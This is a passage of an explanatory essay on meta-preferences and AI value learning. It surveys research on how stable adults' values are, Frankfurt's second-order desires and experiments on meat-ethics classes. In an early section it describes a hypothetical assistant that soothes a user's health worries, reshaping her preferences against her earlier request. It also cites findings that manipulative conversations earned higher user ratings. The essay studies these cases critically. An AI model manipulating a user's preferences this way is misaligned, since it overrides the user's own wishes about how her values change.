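# What studies of human value change imply for learners that respect meta-preferences

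## What are meta-preferences, and why would an AI system that learns values need them?

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including how they may change. A smoker who wishes the craving would go away has one. So does a voter who is happy for a friend to argue her out of an opinion but would hate for an advertiser to trick her out of it. Philosophers have discussed meta-preferences for decades, often in connection with free will. AI researchers became interested more recently, because AI systems now learn what people want, act on it, and can change it in the process.

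Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can respect either her earlier plan or her current wish, but not both. So far, this is the same familiar problem a friend faces when asked to hide someone's cigarettes and later asked to give them back.

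They then suppose that the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, and Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt, and truly satisfied. If asked now, she approves of what the assistant did, but the Alice who made the original request might have found the outcome horrifying and called it manipulation.

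Alice could make the same request for fast food whether she had thought the matter over by herself or the assistant had spent months influencing her. Her approval at the end doesn't show which happened either, because the assistant's soothing would have produced both the appetite and the approval. The assistant also can't be neutral, since obeying her latest request favours the later Alice over the earlier one, and holding her to her first request does the reverse.

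### Preferences, values and value learning

A preference is a person's ranking of options, shown in choices or stated in words. For example, Alice ranks the burger above the salad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same comparative form, "Agent A prefers X to Y". A value is a more general and lasting standard by which a person judges options. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) uses this generality to distinguish values from attitudes and norms, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. Honesty is a value in this sense, and the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) uses it as an example of something that can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers. A woman who values honesty hands back the extra change in a shop and also tells her brother what she thinks of his business plan. Alice's order of fast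 food shows a new preference, at least for tonight, but she may value her health as much as she ever did.

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people want or value from their behaviour, statements or feedback, and acts accordingly. A music service does a simple version of this when it uses the songs a listener skips to choose what to play next. Kanwal and Tran observe in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that most approaches to making AI systems act as people wish treat preferences as fixed targets to be inferred and then optimised.

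Inferring people's preferences is hard even when those preferences don't change. People don't always report them truthfully, and the wording of a question affects their answers. Their choices are ambiguous too. If Alice eats a burger, she may want burgers and be choosing well, or she may want to be healthy and be choosing badly. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a general proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can recover both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from observation alone, without some normative assumption. Change over time makes inference harder still, because the observer must also decide whether a new choice is a lapse or a new preference.

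### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, observed that people want things and also want to have, or not to have, certain wants. A desire to do something is a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack a desire is a second-order one. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats drug addicts wants to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. More often, people want a particular desire to determine what they do, as when a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt called this kind of wish a second-order volition, and thought that nobody could be a person without having some.

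Frankfurt then compares two addicts who always give in to their craving. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A system that learned only from what each man consumed would infer the same preferences for both, and if its job was to satisfy preferences, it would help both of them get the drug. To treat them differently, it would need to know which of his desires, if any, each man wants to act on.

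A well-known difficulty is that if a first-order desire needs the backing of a second-order desire to count as one's own, the second-order desire presumably needs backing too, and so on. Frankfurt revised his account more than once in reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to "satisfaction" with one's motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. Whatever its merits as a theory of autonomy, this isn't much help with Alice, because her assistant removed the restlessness that might have warned her.

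Franklin and colleagues brought the idea to AI and added a distinction between preferences about what one's preferences are or will be and preferences about how they form, which they call preference-change preferences. The word "meta-preference" can cover both, but the second kind matters a lot in Alice's case. She might not mind ending up relaxed about food, but still mind that her assistant talked her into it.

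They also argue that nobody can avoid meta-preferences by idealising preferences. Many writers have proposed that serving someone's interests means respecting the preferences she would have under better conditions, typically with full information, careful reflection, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues reply that this list of conditions is itself a set of meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the heat of the moment and that calm reflection hides them. Choosing calm conditions for such a person overrules her view of how her own preferences should form.

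The argument seems to work only partly. A defender of idealisation could say that full information belongs on the list of conditions for a reason independent of anyone's taste, since a person with false beliefs tends not to get whatever she is after. This is a decent answer for information but a much weaker one for calm or long deliberation, where people differ and the choice of conditions can change the result. The person's own meta-preferences therefore have to play some part in choosing the conditions, even if they don't settle every one. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. For example, someone who badly wants to go to the football should probably go, even if he vaguely wishes he liked opera.

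Ordinary people do volunteer wishes of this kind, at least about machines. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short answers from people in 75 countries to an open question about how an AI model should behave. Without being prompted about influence, 18% said that the model should not sway its users or should not be biased, and some asked it to "leave the decision to the human". The 18% combines both complaints, and a wish for unbiased answers is not quite a wish about how one's own views may change. The answers also averaged only 40 words, so they show what was at the top of people's minds but little about how they would treat a hard case such as Alice's.

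### Legitimate change and endorsement

A change of preference or value is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new preference or value is. Two women give up meat, one after visiting a slaughterhouse and the other after a sect has kept her awake for a week. They now have the same preference, but most people would call only the first woman's change legitimate. People disagree about which ways are acceptable, and Nora Ammann and others try to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones by the process that produced them.

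If we ask a person whether she approves of a change in her values, her answer depends a good deal on when we ask and what she knows. Suppose a man moves in with a vegetarian. If he says on moving day that he wouldn't mind if living with her put him off meat, he gives prior endorsement, which is approval of a possible change before it happens. If two years later he eats no meat and is glad of it, he gives later endorsement. Now suppose his girlfriend reminds him how much he used to love steak and admits that she secretly spoiled the steaks he cooked during their first winter. If he still approves of the change, he gives informed endorsement, because he knows what his earlier view was and what caused the change. If he is furious, he was glad only because he didn't know these things.

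Alice did not endorse the soothing beforehand, and her original request suggested she didn't want it, but she does endorse it afterward. No one has told her what the assistant did and then asked again. That would be worth doing, but it might not settle the matter, because if the assistant has changed the standards by which she judges such things, she may hear the whole story and not object. Kanwal and Tran's test of "reflective endorsement" has the same problem. It judges a course of events by the person's final preferences, so Alice's assistant could well pass. Kanwal and Tran therefore need the separate limits on manipulation that they add.

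Approval in the moment is even weaker evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in separate data on conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, so a system that learned from these ratings would have learned to produce more such conversations. Some users who sent messages that the AI had written for them later expressed regret ("it wasn't me"). Nobody knows how common such regret is, because a transcript seldom shows what a user went on to do, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm.

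### Two opposite errors

An assistant that talks Alice out of her worries changes her in a way she would have rejected beforehand. The opposite error is to block a change that the person would welcome. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The chatbot learned Charlie's preferences at the start, when he endorsed some unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps serving those preferences. It may therefore encourage the patterns he was about to question.

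Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. A chatbot that never changes anyone's outlook is useless as a therapist, but one that can do so without limits may do to Charlie what the assistant did to Alice. Carroll and colleagues compared eight formal objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change, and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be very useful.

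Their formalism, as they point out, has no direct way to represent a preference about influence. Such a preference would carry information that is missing from both the earlier and the later ranking of burgers and salads. Suppose Alice had added on the first day, "Refuse me when I'm tired and hungry, but if I change my mind after seeing my doctor, go along with it, and don't try to change it for me." The assistant would then know that she wanted it to resist a request made late on a bad evening, to accept one made after a good medical check-up, and not to soothe her.

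Most people have never stated such specific wishes, and the assistant could change these wishes too. If it can talk Alice out of worrying about her health, it might also talk her out of wanting protection from such persuasion. So it matters what changes people's values, how long the changes last, and which changes people are glad of afterwards.

### How to read the studies

A panel study asks the same people the same questions several times. Unlike separate surveys of different people, it can show that individuals changed. It doesn't by itself show why they changed, and with only a few rounds it may not show whether a different answer reflects a new view or a temporary fluctuation.

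In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tracked people's moral choices for up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The same six cases appeared twice in every session. On average, people gave a different answer to the same case 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the case was hard. Some of these changes may come from moral reflection and some surely come from fatigue or inattention, but the choices alone don't show which. Only 404 of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks completed three or more sessions, and those who stayed may differ from those who left.

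In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who gets a treatment, such as an argument, a conversation or training, and who goes into a comparison group that gets something else or nothing. Chance makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them beyond what luck would produce is an effect of the treatment. The comparison group helps researchers test other explanations for a change. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen (2026)*, people used an AI daily for a month, with assigned topics of conversation. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would prefer an AI for discussing personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Familiarity with the AI is a poor explanation for that rise, because the share went from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned impersonal topics, who had also used it for a month. The groups started at different levels,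 so the analysis adjusted for people's initial preferences.

An experiment gives an average change, which can come from a few people who changed a lot and many who didn't change at all. The result also covers only the period over which the researchers kept measuring.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect size. The commonest is Cohen's d:

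d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Deflecting the Value Compass (2026)*, a conversation of at most ten minutes with an AI moved people's value ratings towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than a control condition did, with a d of 0.37 to 0.51. Dividing the shift in points by d gives a standard deviation of about 0.84 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average person in the treated group above about 69% of the control group, so the two groups still overlap heavily. The same shift in points would give a larger d in a population whose members differed less, which is one reason to look at the raw figures as well.

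The shift in that experiment faded quickly. The effect size (d) does not reflect this, because a change that lasted for years could have had the same d on the day it was measured. To learn whether the participants would have approved of the shift, researchers have to ask them.

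## How much do adults' moral views and values change over the years?

Someone who answers a moral question differently two years later may have changed her view, or she may return to her usual answer next time. Two answers can't distinguish these cases, but a third helps by showing whether the change lasted. The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, built a test on this idea to compare two models of where a person's answers come from.

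### Settled dispositions and active updating

In the settled dispositions model, each person has a baseline view, formed early in life. Each answer is that baseline plus some temporary influence:

answer now = baseline + temporary influence

In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one:

answer now = previous answer + new influence

One question in the US General Social Survey asks whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a stay-at-home mother. Suppose a man doubts it, then shares an office for a year with a working mother whose children adore her. Under both models, he could give a more favorable answer that year. If he has a settled disposition, he will then drift back to doubt, whereas if he is actively updating, any later change will start from his new view.

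The names "updating" and "settled dispositions" can mislead. "Updating" covers any lasting change, whether it came from good evidence or propaganda. People with settled dispositions may give very different answers from one survey to the next, as long as their answers vary around the same point.

The models make different predictions about a third answer. Under active updating, the second answer already contains whatever was useful in the first, so the best guess for the third is simply the second. Under settled dispositions, both answers are equally good clues to the baseline, so the best guess is their average. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one regression:

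expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third. It is 0 if people answer at random and close to 1 if they are very consistent. φ divides the predictive weight between the two earlier answers. Settled dispositions give a φ of 0.5, and active updating pushes φ towards 1. The constant α accounts for any shift that everyone shares.

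### An answer of 4, then an answer of 6

Suppose Maria rates her agreement with "it is fine to lie to spare someone's feelings" as 4 on a seven-point scale, and as 6 two years later. If both answers count equally, the best guess for her third answer is 5. If the latest answer replaces the earlier one, the best guess is 6. If φ, the weight on the latest answer, is 0.6, the best guess is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2.

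These guesses assume that β is 1. When answers are less reliable, the best guess also moves towards the population average. If that average stays at 4 and β is 0.7, the guess for Maria falls from 5.2 to about 4.8.

Suppose that Maria's baseline stays at 5, and that on any given day she is equally likely to say 4 or 6. An AI system that takes each new answer as her new value will be off by a point every time, and about half the time it asks, it will conclude that her values have changed. Its average squared error in predicting her next answer will be 2. Averaging her last two answers would reduce that to 1.5, and averaging her last ten would reduce it to 1.1. No method could reduce it below 1, because the next answer is itself random.

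If Maria really does change, averaging can misstate her current view. Suppose she says 4 ten times, changes her mind for good, and then says 6 ten times. A system that averages all twenty answers will still put her at 5. So the better rule depends on how often people make lasting changes and on what sort of question they are answering.

### What 183 survey questions show

Kiley and Vaisey applied their regression to 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014. Each group answered three times over four years. The items covered politics, free speech, race, gender, abortion and religion, along with habits such as going to bars.

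For most items, φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, so the second answer was only slightly more informative than the first. For 75 items (about 40%), a model with φ fixed at 0.5 was preferable to one that let φ vary, so those items gave no evidence of lasting change. Many of these items concerned abortion, civil liberties, race and gender.

One item that showed more updating than most (φ = 0.62) asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 switched between the first and second rounds. If every switch had been temporary, about half of these people (129) would have repeated their second answer in the third round, because the first answer was as likely as the second to be the temporary one. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting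 change.

That figure is probably somewhat low, since some people who switched for good will be among the expected 129. If everyone who switched for good kept the new answer, and half of the others repeated it by chance, then 37 people switched for good, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey counted lasting change in under 1% of people on most items, and in no more than 5% on any, so the rates would still be low if they were doubled.

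The exceptions include all six items about gay rights, which showed lasting change in a period when Barack Obama and other political leaders came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Public opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a lot in recent years, but the survey showed little change in individuals' views. Most of the shift seems to have come from younger people replacing older ones, so a country's moral views can change a lot even when few of its citizens change their minds.

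Lasting change was also more common where something external reinforced it. For example, people who start going to church make friends there, and people who buy a gun still have it two years later. Similarly, people who switched political parties tended to stick with the change more than people who changed how liberal or conservative they called themselves.

Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ. This was almost entirely due to people interviewed under different presidents in the first and second rounds, for whom φ reached 0.95. They may have kept the same standards and applied them to a different administration. A system that inferred new political values from their new answers could therefore be wrong, even though those answers lasted.

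Of the 108 items with any evidence of updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age, and in most of these younger people updated more. For political ideology and for whether most people can be trusted, the evidence of updating disappeared after age 30. Older people updated more on a few items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because people don't think hard about that until their own parents are old.

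The method can't distinguish a misread question from a temporary change of view, so errors in the answers pull φ towards 0.5. A φ near 0.5 therefore shows that lasting changes are small compared with temporary ones and errors combined, but it can't show that there are no lasting changes.

The regression measures only how well the third answer can be predicted, so a person who answers the same way twice and then changes adds almost no information. In a second test, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) used more of the data by fitting models to all three answers at once. Roughly speaking, if people have settled dispositions, every pair of their answers should be equally similar. If they update, answers from neighbouring rounds should be more alike than the first and third.

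The study analysed 183 items separately for each of three groups of respondents, which gave 536 sets of answers. The abstract counts these sets as more than 500 questions. A settled model fitted best in 71% of the sets and an updating model in 16%, and the rest were too close to call. Of the 176 items that all three groups answered, the settled model fitted best in every group for 69, and the updating model did so for only three. Those three were all about behaviour: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar.

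Because the data are the same, this is more a check on the statistics than a replication. It also shows that some of the results for individual items are fragile. For fifty-eight items, the favoured model differed between groups, and Vaisey and Kiley note that a few respondents can be enough to change the result.

### Broad values over a decade or more

Most of those items concern particular policies, groups, institutions or habits. Researchers have followed broad values, such as security or independence, for longer.

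Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, studied 1,599 Dutch people who answered the same questions about their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. The correlation between one survey and the next, one to three years later, averaged 0.53. (If people were ranked by how strongly they hold a value, a correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, and 0 would mean that earlier ranks didn't help predict later ones.) The correlation between the first and last surveys, twelve years apart, was 0.44.

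The correlation fell surprisingly little over the longer period, from 0.53 across one gap to 0.44 across all six. If each recorded answer had simply become the person's new value, with earlier answers carrying no extra information, the correlation across all six gaps would have been about 0.53 to the sixth power, or 0.02. The much higher actual figure means that people kept returning to roughly the same baselines, though the small drop suggests that the baselines also moved a little.

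Most of the change was among the youngest people, who were 21 on average when the study began. Over the twelve years they came to care more about security, self-direction and the welfare of others, and less about excitement and power. This group had only 106 people, however, and the people who completed all seven surveys were older on average than those who had started. Leijen and colleagues also found that generations differed in how much they valued pleasure and comfort, but that no generation came to value them more or less as it aged. A survey taken in a single year might have led someone to conclude mistakenly that people lose interest in pleasure as they get older.

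*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) analysed eleven years of the same Dutch panel. It included people who had missed some rounds, for a sample of 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70. About half of the variation in answers was between people, and the other half was within the same person at different times. Differences in people's individual trends over time explained only 1 to 2% of the variation. Most of the within-person half was movement up and down, including errors in answering.

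Some average trends were still clear. Universalism, which here meant caring about peace, freedom and equality, rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year. That adds up to about 0.23 over eleven years, which is a small effect by the usual convention.

The longest record comes from Germany. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of the general population that ran from 1990 to 2016 to study 7,833 people born between 1966 and 1978, whose average age rose from 21 to 45. Among people without a university-level education, the importance of "conservation" values rose from 3.11 to 3.47 on a four-point scale, more than half the 1990 standard deviation, while the importance of "openness to change" fell from 3.00 to 2.57. Most of the change came between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties.

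The labels need some care because this survey measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy relationship, and openness partly by asking about travel. A new father who now cares a lot about having children has changed, but he may not have become more attached to tradition. A second panel, which followed 242 German peace activists for 18 years, instead measured conservation by asking about social order, politeness and respect for tradition. Conservation rose in this group too, from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale.

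Neither panel can fully separate the effects of growing older from the effects of living through those particular years, because everyone in the analysis was born at around the same time. In the general survey, only 22% of people gave answers spanning the whole period.

The more important a value is to someone, the more stable it seems to be. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, found this tendency when they measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, by having them choose the most and least important items from short lists. If Maria has always ranked honesty near the top, its drop to the middle would be more surprising than a similar fall in a value she never cared much about.

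### Why short and long panels give different answers

*Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) examined 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six long-running panels in five countries. It found strong support for the idea that people change in lasting ways as they move through life, and that these changes depend partly on their earlier experiences. This challenges the view that lasting change is rare after the early years. But the lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers fluctuated a lot from year to year.

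Differences in what each method can detect explain much of the apparent conflict with Kiley and Vaisey. The German rise in conservation, 0.36 points in 26 years, averages about 0.03 points every two years. Temporary fluctuations in the answers are many times larger, so a four-year panel could easily miss the trend. A shift that everyone makes together is even harder for Kiley and Vaisey's regression to detect, because it changes the constant α and leaves φ unchanged. And relatively few people marry, have a first child or retire in any given four years.

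Part of the dispute is also about how to judge the competing models. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have mostly asked whether people change, when they should have asked how much. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, it finds that individual change is common but generally small. A study with enough people and years can detect a tiny lasting change and reject the idea that nobody ever changes, while the settled model still better predicts a particular person's next answer.

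Researchers still disagree about whether life events cause adults' views to change. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) points out that both sides expect adults to change only a little, so finding small changes can't settle the question. The study therefore compared people who went through a transition with similar people who had not, or not yet, done so. It covered six transitions (marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement) and 40 measures of political views in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

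The median effect of a life event on political views was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main exception was starting work, after which some views on immigration moved by 0.08 to 0.10. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary life events regularly transform people's politics. Individuals may still change more than the averages suggest, because one person may become more conservative after a divorce while another becomes more liberal. The results also concern political views, whereas Lersch's measures covered a wider range.

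The simplest account that fits all of these panels is that people have a baseline that moves slowly, mostly in early adulthood, and their answers swing temporarily around it by much larger amounts. If so, the best guess for Maria's third answer is usually a little above 5, but it should be closer to 6 if she is 20 or if the whole country has been arguing about the question.

### Judgments about single cases

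People can hold a value steadily and still be unsure what it requires in a particular case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by sacrificing one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed.

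The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On average, 49% of the ratings for a dilemma changed, typically by about two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". Ratings were most stable for a dilemma about killing a patient for a transplant, where 8% crossed the midpoint.

To test whether people had changed their ratings because they had thought it over, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of them back for a third round. Only about 17% of the ratings that changed in the first week came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change. So most of the changes don't seem to have come from reflection, at least not reflection that people remembered.

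They also conclude that the changes did not generally persist, but the evidence for this is weaker. Ratings that had crossed the midpoint in the first week had about five times the odds of other ratings of crossing it in the second week, which would return them to their original side. However, only 12% of all ratings crossed in the second week. If we apply the fivefold odds to that rate, roughly a third of the first week's reversals were undone, and the rest may have lasted at least another week.

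There is little evidence that people are steadier on general principles than on strange dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five. An earlier study, Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared judgments about dilemmas with judgments about the general statements in two moral questionnaires and found them about equally stable. The correlation of 0.66 also can't be compared directly with the Dutch figure of 0.53 for broad values, because the first covers a week and the second covers one to three years.

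According to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the surveys that researchers use to teach AI systems moral preferences from choices between cases almost always question people only once. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, 54% of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale on at least one of six dilemmas within about a week. A system that had questioned them only in the first round would have stored, for more than half of them, at least one moral verdict that they soon reversed.

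## Does argument change moral views, and do the changes last?

Panel studies show how moral views change in ordinary life, but researchers have to run experiments to find out what effect an argument has. They can test arguments made by chatbots or by canvassers, who often add personal stories, but a university class is a simpler case. Several researchers have used classes on eating meat, because students buy food most days and researchers can check their receipts as well as ask about their views.

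### The meat-ethics classes

For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside, to a class on either eating meat or charitable giving. The meat group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the animals' suffering. They discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could also watch an eleven-minute film with footage from factory farms. The charity group did much the same with an article arguing against spending money on luxuries when it could save lives.

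Before the study, all three researchers expected the class to change students' opinions, but only Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel had earlier found that philosophy professors condemn meat-eating far more often than other professors do, yet report eating meat at about the same rate.

About a week after the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group (d = 0.35). The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus receipts for 495 of the students, and looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, which left out most snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The researchers found only one apparent convert to vegetarianism, so most of the drop seems to have come from many students cutting down a little.

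Most students' receipts covered several weeks after the class, and the effect showed no sign of fading. Meat was in 47% of the meat group's larger purchases in the first two weeks after the class and 45% over the whole period. But students made few purchases late in the period, so a slow decline in the effect would have been hard to detect.

Unlike the receipts, a voucher test showed no difference between the groups. The researchers gave students a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, and 10% of each group bought something vegetarian or vegan. Only a third of the students used the voucher, and the result is compatible with a true difference of up to 6 percentage points, so it is weak evidence against what the receipts showed. The argument about charity seems to have failed. Students who read it were slightly less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries.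 They may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the class with 730 students and showed the film to about half of them. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it. The film made no detectable difference. Agreement rose from 35% to 51% among students who saw it and from 37% to 56% among those who didn't. The film didn't increase pledges either. At the end of the class, 36% of those who had seen it and 41% of the others pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours.

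The film may have had more influence on what students bought. The share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw it and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't. It hardly changed among 226 students who took none of the courses. But the receipts came from only 56 students who saw the film and 57 who did not. In an analysis that allowed for differences between individual students, the odds that a purchase contained meat were 32% lower with the film and 23% lower without it. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

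Neither study measured whether students approved of having changed. In the first, they could hardly have given informed approval, because the researchers chose not to tell them afterwards that the vouchers were part of an experiment or that anyone had examined their purchases. In the second, teachers told students before the pledge that the research was about how philosophical teaching affects opinions and food choices. A few days later, 42% of students agreed that they should feel guilty if they ate factory-farmed meat, up from 32% before the class. A student who now feels guilty might be glad she took the class or wish she hadn't, and her questionnaire answers wouldn't show which.

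### A lecture on climate and health

Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante tested the effect of a lecture. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, five of ten economics classes at Occidental College heard a lecture of about 55 minutes on how meat production harms the climate and how a vegetarian diet benefits health. The other five heard about economic inequality. The trial covered 215 students and 49,289 lunches and dinners over an academic year.

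Two accounts of the same trial differ on how long the effect lasted. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the lecture group's purchases, then slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the year. *Eating to Save the Planet*, a Vegan Society briefing, reports that the effect weakened after the first semester but remained statistically significant throughout the year. Both could be true if the effect was small by the last weeks but still visible on average over the second semester.

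A follow-up, *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023), analyzed more than 100,000 meals and found that the lecture reduced meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal over three years. This is hard to reconcile with a full return to the old level within one year. The longer record probably deserves more weight because it contains about twice as many meals. However, the groups differed from the start, with the comparison group already buying meat about 65% of the time.

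If the effect did last three years, it lasted longer than the philosophy studies could have shown. But the students' moral views may not have changed. Some may have avoided meat because they were worried about their hearts rather than the climate, and their purchases can't distinguish between these motives. The purchases also can't show whether students were glad that the lecture had changed their diets.

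### The argument, the images or the teacher

The 2023 study makes it unlikely that the film was necessary. The teacher's example is another possible cause. In the 2020 study, every teaching assistant who taught the meat class was a vegetarian, and the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% under one assistant to 59% under another. Some students may have sensed their teacher's view and gone along with it.

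To test this, Schwitzgebel and colleagues used mostly non-vegetarian assistants in the later study. Meat fell from 28% to 23% of purchases among the non-vegetarians' students, and from 30% to 23% among the vegetarians' students. An assistant's diet seemed to affect opinions when the assistant revealed it. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher scores meant more opposition to eating meat, students averaged 0.32 at the end if their assistants said they were vegetarian and −0.19 if their assistants said they were not. But even students whose assistants said they ate meat became more critical of it, which is hard to explain as a wish to please the teacher. Such a wish could still have played a part, because all the students had read an article against eating meat and none had read one in favour, so they may have guessed which answer the course preferred.

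Other students probably had an influence too, at least on the pledge. The share who took it ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

This leaves the article and the discussion. Neither study separated their effects, or separated the effect of the argument from that of the facts it contains. A student could have learned how factory farms treat chickens, felt disgusted, and never considered whether Rachels's conclusion followed from his premises. Some students may even have bought less meat without changing their opinion of it, because they found it less appetising or began to act on a belief they already held. In the 2020 study, the correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of meat in later purchases was only −0.13.

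### Does moral reasoning only justify intuitions?

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Haidt (2001) argued that moral reasoning doesn't usually cause moral judgments. He proposed that people sense at once that something is wrong and construct their reasons afterwards. If he is right, refuting a person's reasons will often leave her judgment unchanged, because her judgment didn't depend on them.

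The best-known evidence comes from responses to a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together on holiday. The story specifies that nobody is harmed. Stanley (2019) recounts that participants condemned the pair and, when pressed, tended to cite harms such as psychological distress. The experimenter rejected these reasons because they contradicted the story, but most participants still insisted the behaviour was wrong, while admitting they couldn't justify this. Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy called the effect moral dumbfounding. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, which re-examines it, quotes their definition, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

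These people probably did have reasons. A participant may not believe that siblings could do this without harm, even when told that no harm resulted. She may also think that incest is wrong in itself, but assume that the experimenter wouldn't count this as a reason. Even if she has no reason to offer, the story is an extreme case, chosen because nearly everyone recoils from it, so her response doesn't show that reasoning has no effect where feelings are weaker.

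The meat trials are a partial reply to Haidt. A short article and a discussion changed what students thought and what they ate, even though most of them had surely met the subject before. Opinions changed as much without the film as with it. Moral argument can therefore have an effect, but Haidt's model allows for this. In his model, private reasoning can override a weak intuition, and one person's reasons can change another's judgment by giving her a new intuition. Both could have happened in Riverside, since Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the subject partly because they expected students' opinions on it to be unstable, and an article about suffering animals can stir feelings without a film.

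A better test would give two groups the same facts and images, but one group a good argument and the other a bad one. If reasoning matters, the good argument should change more minds. The meat trials didn't make this comparison, so they show that a lesson built around an argument can change people's views, but not that the quality of the argument caused the change.

Some of the laboratory evidence that reasoning changes moral judgments has also weakened. In one experiment, people who first answered puzzles that encourage reflection gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, meaning answers that favour the best overall outcome. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the result, and both failed.

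### Reasoning impartially first

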